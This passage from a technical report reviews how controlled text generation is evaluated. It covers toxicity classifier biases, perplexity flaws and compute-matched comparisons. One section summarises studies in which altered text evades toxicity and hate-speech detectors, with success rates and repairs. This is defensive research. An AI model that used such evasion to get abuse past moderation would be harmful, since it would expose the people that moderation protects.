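Classifiers make the opposite error on counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse, by flagging it as toxic. "He called my sister an idiot, and I told him to stop" mentions an insult but doesn't insult anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes such false alarms to confusing the use of words with their mention. The same confusion would affect scores for the quotation-style completions that Lee and colleagues' method produced.

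### Other languages

Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective scores German text higher than its English translation. On 10,000 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median difference was 0.085, while for Italian tweets it was close to zero. The difference was larger for tweets with higher German scores. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

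To check whether machine translation had softened the insults, Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. In a broader sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, a few exact values made up more than 10% of the scores, which suggests a fault in the model. The bias grows with the score, so it can distort a comparison of two control methods even when both are tested in German. It also makes comparisons of a model's toxicity across languages unreliable.

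Dialects of one language can cause similar errors, as Welbl and colleagues' results for African-American English suggest.

### Sentiment outside film reviews

The sentiment of a word depends on the subject. In a film review, "predictable" is a complaint, but "The trains here are completely predictable" is praise. A classifier trained on film reviews may label the sentence about trains negative. Experiments on sentiment control often risk this error, because openings such as "The lake" and "The chicken" lead to subjects that film critics seldom discuss.

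Researchers measure how much a classifier suffers on unfamiliar text as the difference between its accuracy on its training domain and its accuracy elsewhere. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this measure for BOSS, a benchmark whose sentiment task trains classifiers on Amazon reviews and tests them on text from other sources. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which uses BOSS for both sentiment and toxicity, explains that the shifted test sets are ones on which the original classifier does poorly. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change of subject.

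Sarcasm is harder for a classifier to detect than a change of subject. In "Oh wonderful, the soup is cold again", a classifier that takes the strongly positive word "wonderful" literally will reward a control method for writing the sentence. More training on restaurant reviews would help the classifier interpret "cold", but might not teach it when "wonderful" is sincere.

### Text altered to mislead a classifier

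Small changes to a text can hide a lot of abuse from a classifier. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) altered comments automatically, without access to the classifiers they were testing. A classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, caught 91% of toxic Wikipedia comments before the changes and 60% after. On tweets, the share fell from 72% to 34%. Ten people rated the original and altered versions of 200 comments, and their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly, although a test of that size could miss a small difference.

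Model-written hate is also easy to disguise. Shen and colleagues found that the most effective alterations got the great majority of hateful texts past each of three detectors. Becker and colleagues reproduced this result but found that 5% of the original test texts had passed one detector before any alteration, because the original study had selected texts with one threshold and judged them with another. OpenAI's newer moderation model was slightly more robust than the older one.

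Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, and used full access to the internals of the four resulting classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy was between 78% and 86% on balanced test sets, but fell to between 0.06% and 0.21% on altered text.

However, these near-zero figures cover only the texts on which the alteration succeeded, which were 33% of the texts for RoBERTa on Jigsaw and 61% to 69% for the other three classifiers. Accuracy over all the texts that the researchers tried to alter could therefore have been as high as 67% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw and 31% to 39% for the others.

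The researchers then looked for the parts of each classifier that the alterations exploited. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. On Jigsaw, disabling one head restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on the altered texts for RoBERTa and 50.5 points for BERT. On ToxiGen, disabling the head with the largest effect restored about 24 points for either model.

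Much of the accuracy restored on Jigsaw may come from harmless texts that the classifier no longer flags. RoBERTa's most important head mainly detects toxic text, so disabling it makes the classifier more likely to call a text harmless. The altered texts came from a collection that was only 7.9% toxic, and calling everything harmless would be right for about 92% of that collection. The loss of accuracy on ordinary text also depends on how much of that text is toxic. Disabling two heads lowered accuracy on the mostly harmless collection by at most 0.6 points, but disabling just the main RoBERTa head lowered it by 11.6 points on a balanced set.

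Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared disabling two heads with two ways of retraining the classifier: adversarial training, which exposes it to small worst-case disturbances of its input, and adding altered texts to the training data. The table gives accuracy on altered text, with accuracy on ordinary text in brackets.

| Classifier | Two heads disabled | Adversarial training | Altered texts added |
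|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

On ToxiGen, both kinds of retraining did better than disabling heads, and neither reduced accuracy on ordinary text. On Jigsaw, disabling heads did at least as well as retraining, and adding altered texts reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 6 to 11 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the Jigsaw classifiers relying heavily on one head, whereas the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many. Adversarial training was also unstable on Jigsaw. The table shows its best result for each classifier, but one more pass through the training data reduced BERT's accuracy on altered text from 42.7% to 10.9%.

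Disabling heads helped some groups more than others. For BERT on Jigsaw, it restored 49.7 points of accuracy on altered texts that mention Black people, 57.5 on those that mention white people and 90.0 on those that mention Hindus. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for texts about Chinese people to 43.2 for texts about Native Americans. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these differences as unequal vulnerability. But accuracy started near zero overall, so the figures mostly measure how much the repair helps each group, not how easy it is to alter texts about them. Some of the highest figures, including the one for Hindus, come from fewer than 30 texts.

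Control methods that follow a classifier's gradients, such as PPLM, use the same kind of access to its internals as gradient-based attacks. The base model's probabilities usually keep these methods away from the strangest text, so the worst cases found by attacks do not predict their error rates. But those cases show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still make severe errors on text very close to it.

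### Finding errors that an average hides

Functional tests check one ability at a time, using short texts with an obvious right answer. Many use pairs in which a small change should reverse the label, such as "I would recommend this café" and "I would not recommend this café". Suppose a sentiment classifier ignores "not", and the right answer depends on a negation in 5% of the sentences in an ordinary test set. If it gets all of those wrong and 98% of the others right, its accuracy is still 93%, and the problem is not visible from that figure. The café pair reveals the problem because the classifier gives both sentences the same high positive score. More pairs with other verbs and subjects would show how general the error is.

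*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for hate speech, made up of 3,728 short texts. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. In December 2020, Perspective's score for attacks on identity classified 76.6% of the texts correctly, but its accuracy on individual tests ranged from almost zero to 100%.

| Test | Correct |
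|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 84.1% |
| Positive statements that name a group | 54.0% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | 3.8% |

Negation remained a problem. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) report in *Not-in-Perspective* that "not an idiot" received a toxicity score of 0.932. Their fix scores the negated phrase separately and subtracts the result from one, which gives 0.068. They apply it only to phrases that score above 0.5, because it would otherwise give a harmless phrase such as "not changing" a high toxicity score.

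Counterfactual pairs instead make a change that should not alter the classification. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues replaced the marginalised group named in a sentence with the corresponding dominant group, for example "gay" with "straight". They used about 25,700 pairs built from templates and 9,190 from real posts. Terms for gay people scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, compared with 0.05 for LGBTQ+ terms as a whole. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white".

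Researchers have extended both kinds of test. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, though it leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tests whether language models judge the same statements consistently across dialects.

Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a functional test shows only that one particular weakness is absent. Their test texts average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when it is hateful, and Alexiou and Mertoguno left out sarcasm for a similar reason. A judge could therefore pass either set of tests and still take every sarcastic remark literally.

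### Testing the judge on controlled text

Error rates measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. In *HateBench*, by Shen and colleagues, Perspective's F1 on human-written text was 0.80 for gay people and 0.76 for straight people. On model-written text, it was 0.67 for gay people and 0.83 for straight people. Language-model judges have the same problem. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts and checked 100 texts from each model by hand. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human label on 1% of GPT-3.5's texts and 36% of OPT's.

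A benchmark author therefore needs to measure the judge's errors on the controlled outputs themselves, separately for each method. Let m be the share of outputs that the judge flags, c the share of toxic outputs that it catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The true share of toxic outputs is then

t = (m − f) / (c − f)

Suppose that two methods tie on a benchmark because the judge flags 5% of each method's outputs. If Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments apply to the first method, 2.2% of its outputs are toxic. If Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen apply to the second, 16.2% of its outputs are toxic.

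People can also estimate the true share of toxic outputs by labelling some flagged and some unflagged outputs, with the prompts visible. Suppose the judge flags 5% of the outputs and 60% of those are toxic, which contributes 3 percentage points. If readers find 12 toxic texts among 300 unflagged ones, that is 4% of the remaining 95%, or another 3.8 points. The estimated true share is then about 6.8%, more than half of which the judge missed. With 300 labels, the unflagged part has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so labelling more unflagged texts is usually the best way to make the estimate more precise.

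## What does perplexity reveal about the cost of control?

Researchers usually treat a rise in perplexity as the trade-off for a better attribute score. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the language model scoring it.

### Why one setting is not enough

How much control harms fluency depends on its strength. At low strength, a method mostly chooses among continuations that already have a high probability under the base model. At high strength, it also picks improbable ones if the classifier scores them highly, and many of these are improbable because they read badly. The table shows invented results for two methods that steer towards positive text.

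| Strength | Method A: positive share, perplexity | Method B: positive share, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60%, 22 | 60%, 30 |
| Medium | 75%, 30 | 75%, 34 |
| High | 90%, 80 | 90%, 45 |

Method A has lower perplexity when the methods are compared at 60% positive, but B has lower perplexity at 90%. If A runs at medium strength and B at high, A has lower perplexity and B has a higher positive share, so neither is better on both measures. Plotting perplexity against positive share for each method shows that A is better up to a little over 75% positive and B is better beyond that. Matching the strength settings would not help, because each method's setting has its own units.

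Perplexity can reveal a large difference between methods with similar attribute scores. In *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), five language models continued highly toxic prompts. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's token-by-token guidance, lowered the average Perspective toxicity score from 0.351 to 0.286. PREADD, which adjusts token scores by comparing the model's predictions under different prompts, lowered it to 0.287. But perplexity was 368 with FUDGE and 58 with PREADD, compared with 33 without control. On a broader set of prompts, where the base models wrote much less toxic text, perplexity was only 53 with FUDGE and 47 with PREADD. Each method was tested at only one strength, so a weaker setting of FUDGE might have given a better tradeoff between toxicity and perplexity.

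Averaging perplexities directly can also exaggerate such gaps. If nine texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 3,000, the direct average is 327, but averaging the losses and then taking the exponential gives 48.

A full curve of control against perplexity matters less when one method is better on both. When Singhal and colleagues steered SSD-LM towards toxic text by following a classifier's gradients, a held-out classifier flagged 22.6% of the texts as toxic, and perplexity rose from 23.2 to 40.3. When they used eight particles and no gradients, the held-out classifier flagged 29.7%, and perplexity was 23.9.

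Otherwise, researchers can compare methods at matched perplexity. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) does this for a model that plans its text with diffusion before writing it, and reports lower average toxicity than DExperts at comparable perplexity. *Steering at the Source* (2026), on steering a model's persona, instead reduces each method's curve of trait score against coherence to one number. For every level of coherence, it takes the highest trait score the method reaches at that coherence or better, then averages these scores over a shared coherence range. It uses this measure because the curves often cross and sometimes bend back on themselves. However, the average depends on the lowest coherence the researchers accept, and two methods whose curves cross can have the same average.

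The best trade-off between control and fluency also depends on the task. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trained a policy to adjust the strength of control, with separate rewards for control and fluency. For rewriting positive text as negative, accuracy was at least 99.4% under every weighting of the two rewards, so favouring fluency barely reduced it. In the opposite direction, accuracy was only 35% to 40%, and favouring control worked best.

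### Making fluency the reward

If perplexity measured fluency well, lowering it should also make text more grammatical. Singhal and colleagues tested something close to this by steering two diffusion models with four particles and one of three fluency rewards. The first two rewarded low perplexity, one under GPT-2 and the other under a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The third came from a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They reported perplexity under GPT2-XL.

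| Model and reward | Perplexity | Acceptability | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, none | 85.3 | 28.9 | 57% |
| MDLM, GPT-2 perplexity | 49.0 | 39.8 | 52% |
| MDLM, trigram perplexity | 40.3 | 37.0 | 50% |
| MDLM, acceptability | 73.6 | 69.8 | 59% |
| SSD-LM, none | 23.2 | 68.3 | 46% |
| SSD-LM, GPT-2 perplexity | 11.0 | 80.0 | 40% |
| GPT-2 Medium, none | 14.1 | 87.6 | 54% |

Rewarding low GPT-2 perplexity cut MDLM's perplexity by 43% but raised acceptability by only 11 points. Rewarding acceptability raised it by 41 points and cut perplexity by just 14%. The two measures of fluency therefore overlap much less than one might expect. (The acceptability gain is probably flattering, since a CoLA classifier was both reward and judge. GPT-2 and GPT2-XL are also close relatives.)

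The trigram reward lowered perplexity under GPT2-XL even more than the GPT-2 reward did, although a trigram model does not measure whether a whole sentence is coherent. For text as rough as MDLM's, much of the perplexity score seems to depend on whether neighbouring words fit together. Steering SSD-LM brought its perplexity below that of GPT-2 Medium, but the steered text was still less acceptable and used a narrower vocabulary.

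### Why repetitive text scores well

A short formula explains why low perplexity can reflect a loss of variety. Let q be the distribution of the controlled model's texts and s that of the scoring model. The average loss that the scoring model assigns to a whole text is

average loss = H(q) + D(q ‖ s)

where D is the KL divergence and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how varied its texts are. The loss falls if q moves closer to s, but it also falls if q simply becomes less varied.

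The three continuations of "The film was" from the start of this report, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, show the effect. When the base model scores its own output, the divergence is zero and the average loss is its entropy, 0.90 nats. If another model always writes "two hours long.", the base model gives that output a loss of −ln 0.60 = 0.51 nats. The second model therefore has a lower perplexity than the base model, even though its divergence from the base model is 0.51 nats and it can write only one sentence.

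*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) presents untrained generators that exploit this weakness. One of them, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a web corpus in order of frequency. The table compares it with human web text and three trained diffusion models.

| Source | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
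| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |

The list of common tokens has better perplexity than Plaid and far better perplexity than MDLM. Researchers often report unigram entropy as a safeguard. If f(w) is the share of a text's tokens that are w, unigram entropy is −Σ f(w) log f(w), so a text made of one repeated token scores zero. Periodic-400 has the highest value in the table because each text contains 400 different tokens. The safeguard fails because it measures variety only within each text, and Periodic-400 produces the same text every time.

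The other two measures compare texts with one another. Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the rest of the model's output, and it reaches 1 when all the texts are identical. MAUVE uses features from a language model to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and its best score is 1. Both give Periodic-400 poor scores, and they also show that CoBit-M's low perplexity comes with heavy repetition across texts. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its perplexity but moved its output further from human text by another such measure.

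Work on control has found less extreme cases. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that the perplexity of steered text did not match ratings of its coherence. It suggests that repetition is the reason, since the scoring model gives a token a high probability after it has already appeared twenty times. Bland text can also have low perplexity. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the task was to combine two kinds of trait in one description. The lowest perplexity, about 20, came from generic phrases that never combined them, while a method that combined them 99.87% of the time had a perplexity of about 68.

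### A rounding error that looked like fluency

Masked diffusion models once seemed to write more fluently than ordinary language models if they took enough steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this result to limited numerical precision.

The sampling code draws a token at random by adding a random bonus g to each token's log probability, log π, and picking the token with the largest sum. The bonus is g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic g has no upper limit, but in 32-bit arithmetic the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so g cannot exceed 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is 36.7.

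The lower limit matters because "stay masked" is one of the options and is nearly always chosen. Early in a run of 10,000 steps, a position has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being filled at each step. A token that should fill it one time in a thousand therefore has a one in ten million chance at that step, and it needs a very large bonus to be chosen. Under the 32-bit limit, it is chosen only about 55% as often as it should be. A token ten times rarer is chosen less than 1% as often as it should be. Common words take the place of these rare tokens, much as they would at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is.

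With 2,048 steps, Zheng and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 31 in 32-bit arithmetic to 126 in 64-bit, and unigram entropy rose from 5.17 to 5.66. When they kept 64 bits but imposed the old limit on g, perplexity fell to 29, which confirmed that the limit was the cause. This comparison used only eight texts per version, but larger tests showed the same pattern. After the correction, masked diffusion models had perplexities of around 100, compared with less than 40 for an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data.

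Later papers have adjusted their methods. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports perplexity at both precisions, and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses 64 bits throughout. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also raises its model's temperature until its token entropy is comparable to that of competing models. Controlled and uncontrolled texts need to be generated with the same precision, temperature and number of steps. Otherwise, a difference in sampling can be mistaken for an effect of control.

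Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show that ordinary temperature settings can have a similar effect. By the formula above, a drop of 0.3 nats per token in entropy lowers perplexity by 26% if the divergence stays the same. Small changes in temperature reversed the ranking of three diffusion models without producing obviously degenerate text. The paper therefore recommends running each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against unigram entropy. The model Duo had the best perplexity at the entropy of human text, but another model, CANDI, had the best entropy at the perplexity of human text.

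This comparison is valid only if unigram entropy ranks models by how varied their output is. Pynadath and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation for the models they compare. But it fails completely for Franca and Tong's generators, and CoBit-M, a trained model, has normal unigram entropy yet repeats itself from one text to the next. A control method that narrows the output to a few safe texts could also have normal unigram entropy, so temperature curves also need a measure that compares different texts.

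### The scoring model, the length and the prompt

Text length affects perplexity even when the quality of the writing does not change. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones and that punctuation can shift the score considerably. Short texts score higher partly because the first token has no context. If the loss is 8 nats on the first token and 3 on every later one, a 10-token text has a perplexity of 33 and a 50-token text has a perplexity of 22. A control method that makes texts longer will then seem to make them more fluent.

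What perplexity measures depends on the scoring model. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) measures the perplexity of detoxified text with the uncontrolled base model. This shows how far the text departs from what the base model would usually generate, but it penalises improvements as well as damage. A separate scoring model avoids this, though its scores still depend on which text that model treats as likely.

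Perplexity understates the fluency of text that the scoring model has rarely seen. Welbl and colleagues found losses that correspond to perplexities of 252 for tweets in African-American English and 118 for tweets in white-aligned English. If their model were used for scoring, a control method could halve perplexity just by switching from the first dialect to the second. Toxic text also scores worse. Their unfiltered model gave the most toxic web documents 1.4 times the perplexity of the least toxic ones, and their most strictly filtered model gave them 2.9 times. Scoring with the filtered model would therefore make a method that raises toxicity look more damaging to fluency, and detoxification look more beneficial.

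Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, use a score that corrects for rare words. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, is

SLOR(x) = ( log p(x) − log u(x) ) / n

where u(x) is the product of the individual tokens' overall frequencies and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that one text costs 3 nats per token and its words, taken separately, would cost 7. Another text, full of rare names, costs 4.5, and its words would cost 9. The second has a perplexity of 90 against the first's 20, but its SLOR is higher, 4.5 against 4. SLOR doesn't correct for a dialect's unfamiliar grammar, however, and it makes repetition look even better if the repeated word is rare.

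Perplexity is also a weak test of whether a continuation fits its prompt. After "The soup arrived", the sentence "The goalkeeper saved a late penalty" is fluent but irrelevant. If the scoring model is given only the continuation, the change of subject has no effect on perplexity. If it is given the prompt too, the total loss on the first few tokens may be 6 nats higher than usual, but averaged over 50 tokens that raises perplexity by only 13%.

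### How a filter can hide a missing subject

Some researchers instead measure the controlled model's perplexity on existing human text, to see whether the model has lost any general ability. Welbl and colleagues prove that this test can miss a severe loss when the control method filters finished output.

Suppose the base model writes texts until the filter accepts one, and the filter accepts text x with probability c(x), which is never less than ε. The filtered model's distribution is

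q(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Z is at most one, so dividing by it cannot make q(x) smaller. Since c(x) is at least ε, it follows that q(x) ≥ ε · p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

−(1/n) ln q(x) ≤ −(1/n) ln p(x) − (1/n) ln ε

The left side is the filtered model's loss per token, and the first term on the right is the base model's. Filtering therefore adds at most −ln(ε)/n to the loss. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that is at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046 nats, an increase in perplexity of less than 5%. The increase is small because the filter makes a single decision about each text, and the effect of that decision on the loss is averaged over all the tokens.

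If 5% of the base model's texts are about women actors, and a biased filter accepts only 1% of those but all other texts, their share of the output falls to about 0.05%. On a test set of 100-token documents with the original mix of subjects, the loss rises by 0.0018 nats per token, or 0.2% in perplexity. Counting the texts about women actors among 1,000 generated texts would reveal the problem, since the expected number falls from 50 to less than one.

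A stricter filter raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of ε. Reducing ε from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million only doubles the limit. Welbl and colleagues extend the warning to models trained on filtered data. If a base model matched its training data exactly, filtering its output and training a new model on what remained would be the same as filtering the data. The new model could have a low loss and still avoid the subject. Real training is less exact, but a small rise in loss still doesn't show that a filter is unbiased, though a large rise for one group's texts is evidence of bias.

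### What to measure alongside perplexity

KL divergence from the base model detects the collapse that perplexity scores favorably, and was 0.51 nats for the model that always wrote "two hours long." But the missing subject barely affects it. D(q ‖ p) is about 0.05 nats for a whole text from the biased filter, because this form of the divergence averages over what the controlled model still writes. KL divergence also includes every departure from the base model, even those that control is meant to produce. It is hard to compute for particle methods because they don't give a probability for each finished text.

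Diversity measures have the opposite weakness to perplexity, because nonsense can score high on them. When the gradient method raised SSD-LM's perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3, distinct-1 also rose, from 46% to 53%. Control should also reduce diversity somewhat, since a model that writes only praise should vary less than one that writes every kind of review. Some drop in MAUVE is expected for the same reason, so the human texts used for comparison should have the target attribute.

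*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* measures relevance as the cosine similarity between vectors representing the prompt and the continuation. On highly toxic prompts, relevance averaged 0.44 without control and 0.36 with FUDGE, so FUDGE's text was further from the subject as well as less fluent. But a continuation can also resemble an abusive prompt by being abusive. The version of the paper's method whose prompt lists words to use and avoid had the highest relevance, 0.45, and its text was more toxic than uncontrolled text.

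Human ratings of fluency avoid the scoring model's biases, but the rating task must be able to show differences between texts. Welbl and colleagues' raters gave the uncontrolled model's text 0.98 out of 1 for grammar and detoxified text almost the same. Pairwise comparisons can detect smaller differences. In Franca and Tong's study, nine people made 300 choices in total between 35-word extracts, and two diffusion models ranked slightly above real human text. The order is uncertain because each source had only a few dozen comparisons, and such short extracts can't show whether a text loses coherence later on.

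The language model Nemotron ranked the same sources much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Neither kind of judge can detect collapse by looking at texts one at a time, because a model that always produced the same excellent paragraph would win every comparison. Raters could read several outputs for the same prompt side by side, which would make the repetition obvious.

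## Which methods come out ahead at equal compute?

Almost any control method can raise its attribute score by using more computation. When Dang and colleagues steered the small diffusion model MDLM towards positive sentiment, best-of-n succeeded on 36.7% of texts with four draws each and on 99.6% with 64. We learn very little about a new method if it beats best-of-4 but uses as much computation as 64 draws, so researchers try to give every method in a comparison the same compute budget. But they measure compute in different units, and which method wins can depend on the unit.

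### Five ways to measure a budget

Dang and colleagues measure compute by the number of particles, so they treat a search with 16 particles as equal to best-of-16. If all methods take the same number of steps, this is equivalent to counting generator passes (forward passes through the language model that writes the text). *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* and *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* count generator passes directly. Neither measure includes classifier passes. Best-of-8 needs eight of these, one for each finished text, while a search with eight particles that scores four drafts per particle at each of 50 checks needs 1,600.

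Lee and colleagues count the total number of passes, weighting classifier and generator passes equally. This is roughly fair for MDLM, which has 110 million parameters, because the usual toxicity classifier has about 125 million. A generator pass probably takes about 50% more compute than a classifier pass, because the generator also computes a score for each of some 50,000 tokens at every position. For LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, equal weights greatly exaggerate the compute used by the classifier, which is 64 times smaller.

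*FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) measured seconds per text. This includes time spent on work that a count of forward passes leaves out, such as computing gradients, but it depends on the hardware, the batch size and how well the code is written.

Some researchers compare methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the text has moved, not how much computation it took. If 0.3% of the base model's texts are toxic and the target is 50%, the smallest divergence that reaches the target is about 2.2 nats. Best-of-n needs 231 draws per text, and its divergence can reach 4.4 nats because it also favours the highest-scoring texts among the toxic ones. A trained model could in principle reach 50% at 2.2 nats and write each text only once.

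| Study | Unit | Steps per text | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | Generator passes | 50 | Some figures match earlier published ones |
| TReASURe | Generator passes | About 128, but 1,000 for its rivals | Rerun with released code |
| Lee and colleagues | Generator and classifier passes | 1,000 for MDLM, 64 for LLaDA | Rerun |
| Dang and colleagues | Particles | 1,024 for MDLM, 50 for LLaDA | Rerun |
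| Thaker and colleagues | Seconds | Varies with the text | Rerun |

### Why best-of-n does badly on rare attributes

Best-of-n succeeds if at least one draw has the attribute. If each draw has it with probability q, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table compares this formula with the rates that Dang and colleagues measured on MDLM. The 12% is close to the share of uncontrolled MDLM texts that the TReASURe paper reports as positive.

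| Draws | Formula, q = 0.3% | Toxic, measured | Formula, q = 12% | Positive, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 40% | 36.7% |
| 8 | 2.4% | – | 64% | – |
| 16 | 4.7% | 11.4% | 87% | 79.9% |
| 64 | 17% | 33.8% | 99.97% | 99.6% |

The formula fits positive sentiment well. For toxicity, the measured rates are higher than it predicts and fit a base rate between 0.5% and 0.8%, not the usual 0.3%. This is not surprising, since the 0.3% figure comes from about one toxic text in 300.

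A particle method does better than independent sampling on rare attributes because it can reach them in stages. Suppose a text becomes toxic by passing four stages, each with a probability of 23.4%, which gives 0.3% overall. With eight particles, the chance that at least one passes the first stage is 88%. The sampler then copies the successful particles to fill all eight places, so the chance is 88% again at each later stage. The chance of getting through all four is 60%, compared with 2.4% for eight independent draws. Real texts do not have such clean stages, and the method only works if the classifier's scores on unfinished texts indicate which ones are likely to end up with the attribute.

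Dang and colleagues steered LLaDA-8B toward toxic text with a budget of 16 particles. Best-of-n produced toxic text 9.0% of the time, compared with 43.2% for Feynman–Kac steering (the plain particle method) and 48.3% for their own trajectory refinement. On MDLM, with ordinary unmasking and random drafts, trajectory refinement reached 26.8% and best-of-n 11.4%. For positive sentiment, trajectory refinement led by only 82.7% to 79.9% with 16 particles, and best-of-n was slightly ahead with 64, at 99.6% to 99.1%. The base model already produces positive text one time in eight, so a more sophisticated search can improve little on best-of-n.

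In these tests, trajectory refinement ran only one round instead of several, and one of its particles had to follow a fixed history, which left fewer to explore. With four particles, its toxic rate on MDLM was 1.3% to 1.6%, below that of best-of-4. In a separate test with longer texts, Dang and colleagues divided a budget of 16 particles in different ways. One search with 16 particles made 81.3% of texts toxic, while eight rounds with two particles made 15.7% toxic. With a budget of 64, every division made between 96.3% and 97.7% toxic.

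Details outside the search algorithm had larger effects. With 16 particles and the same trajectory refinement, choosing likely tokens for the drafts instead of sampling them at random raised the toxic rate on MDLM from 26.8% to 78.8%. Letting the base model mask and rewrite its earlier tokens raised it to 84.8%, and the two changes together raised it to 91.1%. A comparison of two search algorithms is therefore not very informative unless both use the same drafting and unmasking procedures.

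### The classifier passes that nested sampling leaves out

In the nested Monte Carlo paper, three particle methods used the same number of generator passes to steer MDLM toward toxic text. With four particles, nested sampling made 39% of the texts toxic, its fully adapted version 40% and the plain particle method 25%. Best-of-n reached 2.2%. A held-out classifier labeled 31% of the texts toxic for nested sampling, 39% for the fully adapted version and 19% for the plain method.

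Nested sampling used more classifier passes than the plain method. With N particles, M candidate next steps for each and K drafts per candidate, it needs N · M · K classifier passes per step, compared with N · K for the plain method. The weights also depend on the estimate for the parent, the particle before the step, but the sampler already has that. With N = 4, M = 8 and K = 4, nested sampling needs 128 passes per step instead of 16, or 6,400 instead of 800 over 50 steps. The generator makes 200 passes over those 50 steps with either method.

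The paper leaves these passes out on the grounds that a reward model typically takes less compute to run than the diffusion model. That is hardly true of MDLM, which is about the size of the classifier. The table adds the reward-model and diffusion-model passes together.

| Method | Particles | Candidates | Drafts | Generator + classifier passes per step | Toxic, guiding classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier |
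|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | – | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 25% | 19% |
| Plain | 8 | – | 4 | 8 + 32 = 40 | 57% | 48% |
| Nested | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 + 128 = 132 | 39% | 31% |
| Fully adapted | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 + 128 = 132 | 40% | 39% |
| Plain | 8 | – | 16 | 8 + 128 = 136 | 67% | 59% |
| Nested | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 + 256 = 264 | 70% | 56% |
| Fully adapted | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 + 256 = 264 | 68% | 60% |

At four generator passes per step, nested sampling does better than the plain method. At about 135 passes in total, the plain method with eight particles and 16 drafts does much better on both classifiers. Even with only four drafts and 40 passes, it beats nested sampling with four particles. With a generator as large as LLaDA-8B, the plain method with eight particles would instead use more compute than nested sampling with four. At that size, 64 classifier passes take about as much compute as one generator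 pass, so nested sampling would use the equivalent of six generator passes per step and the plain method 8.5.

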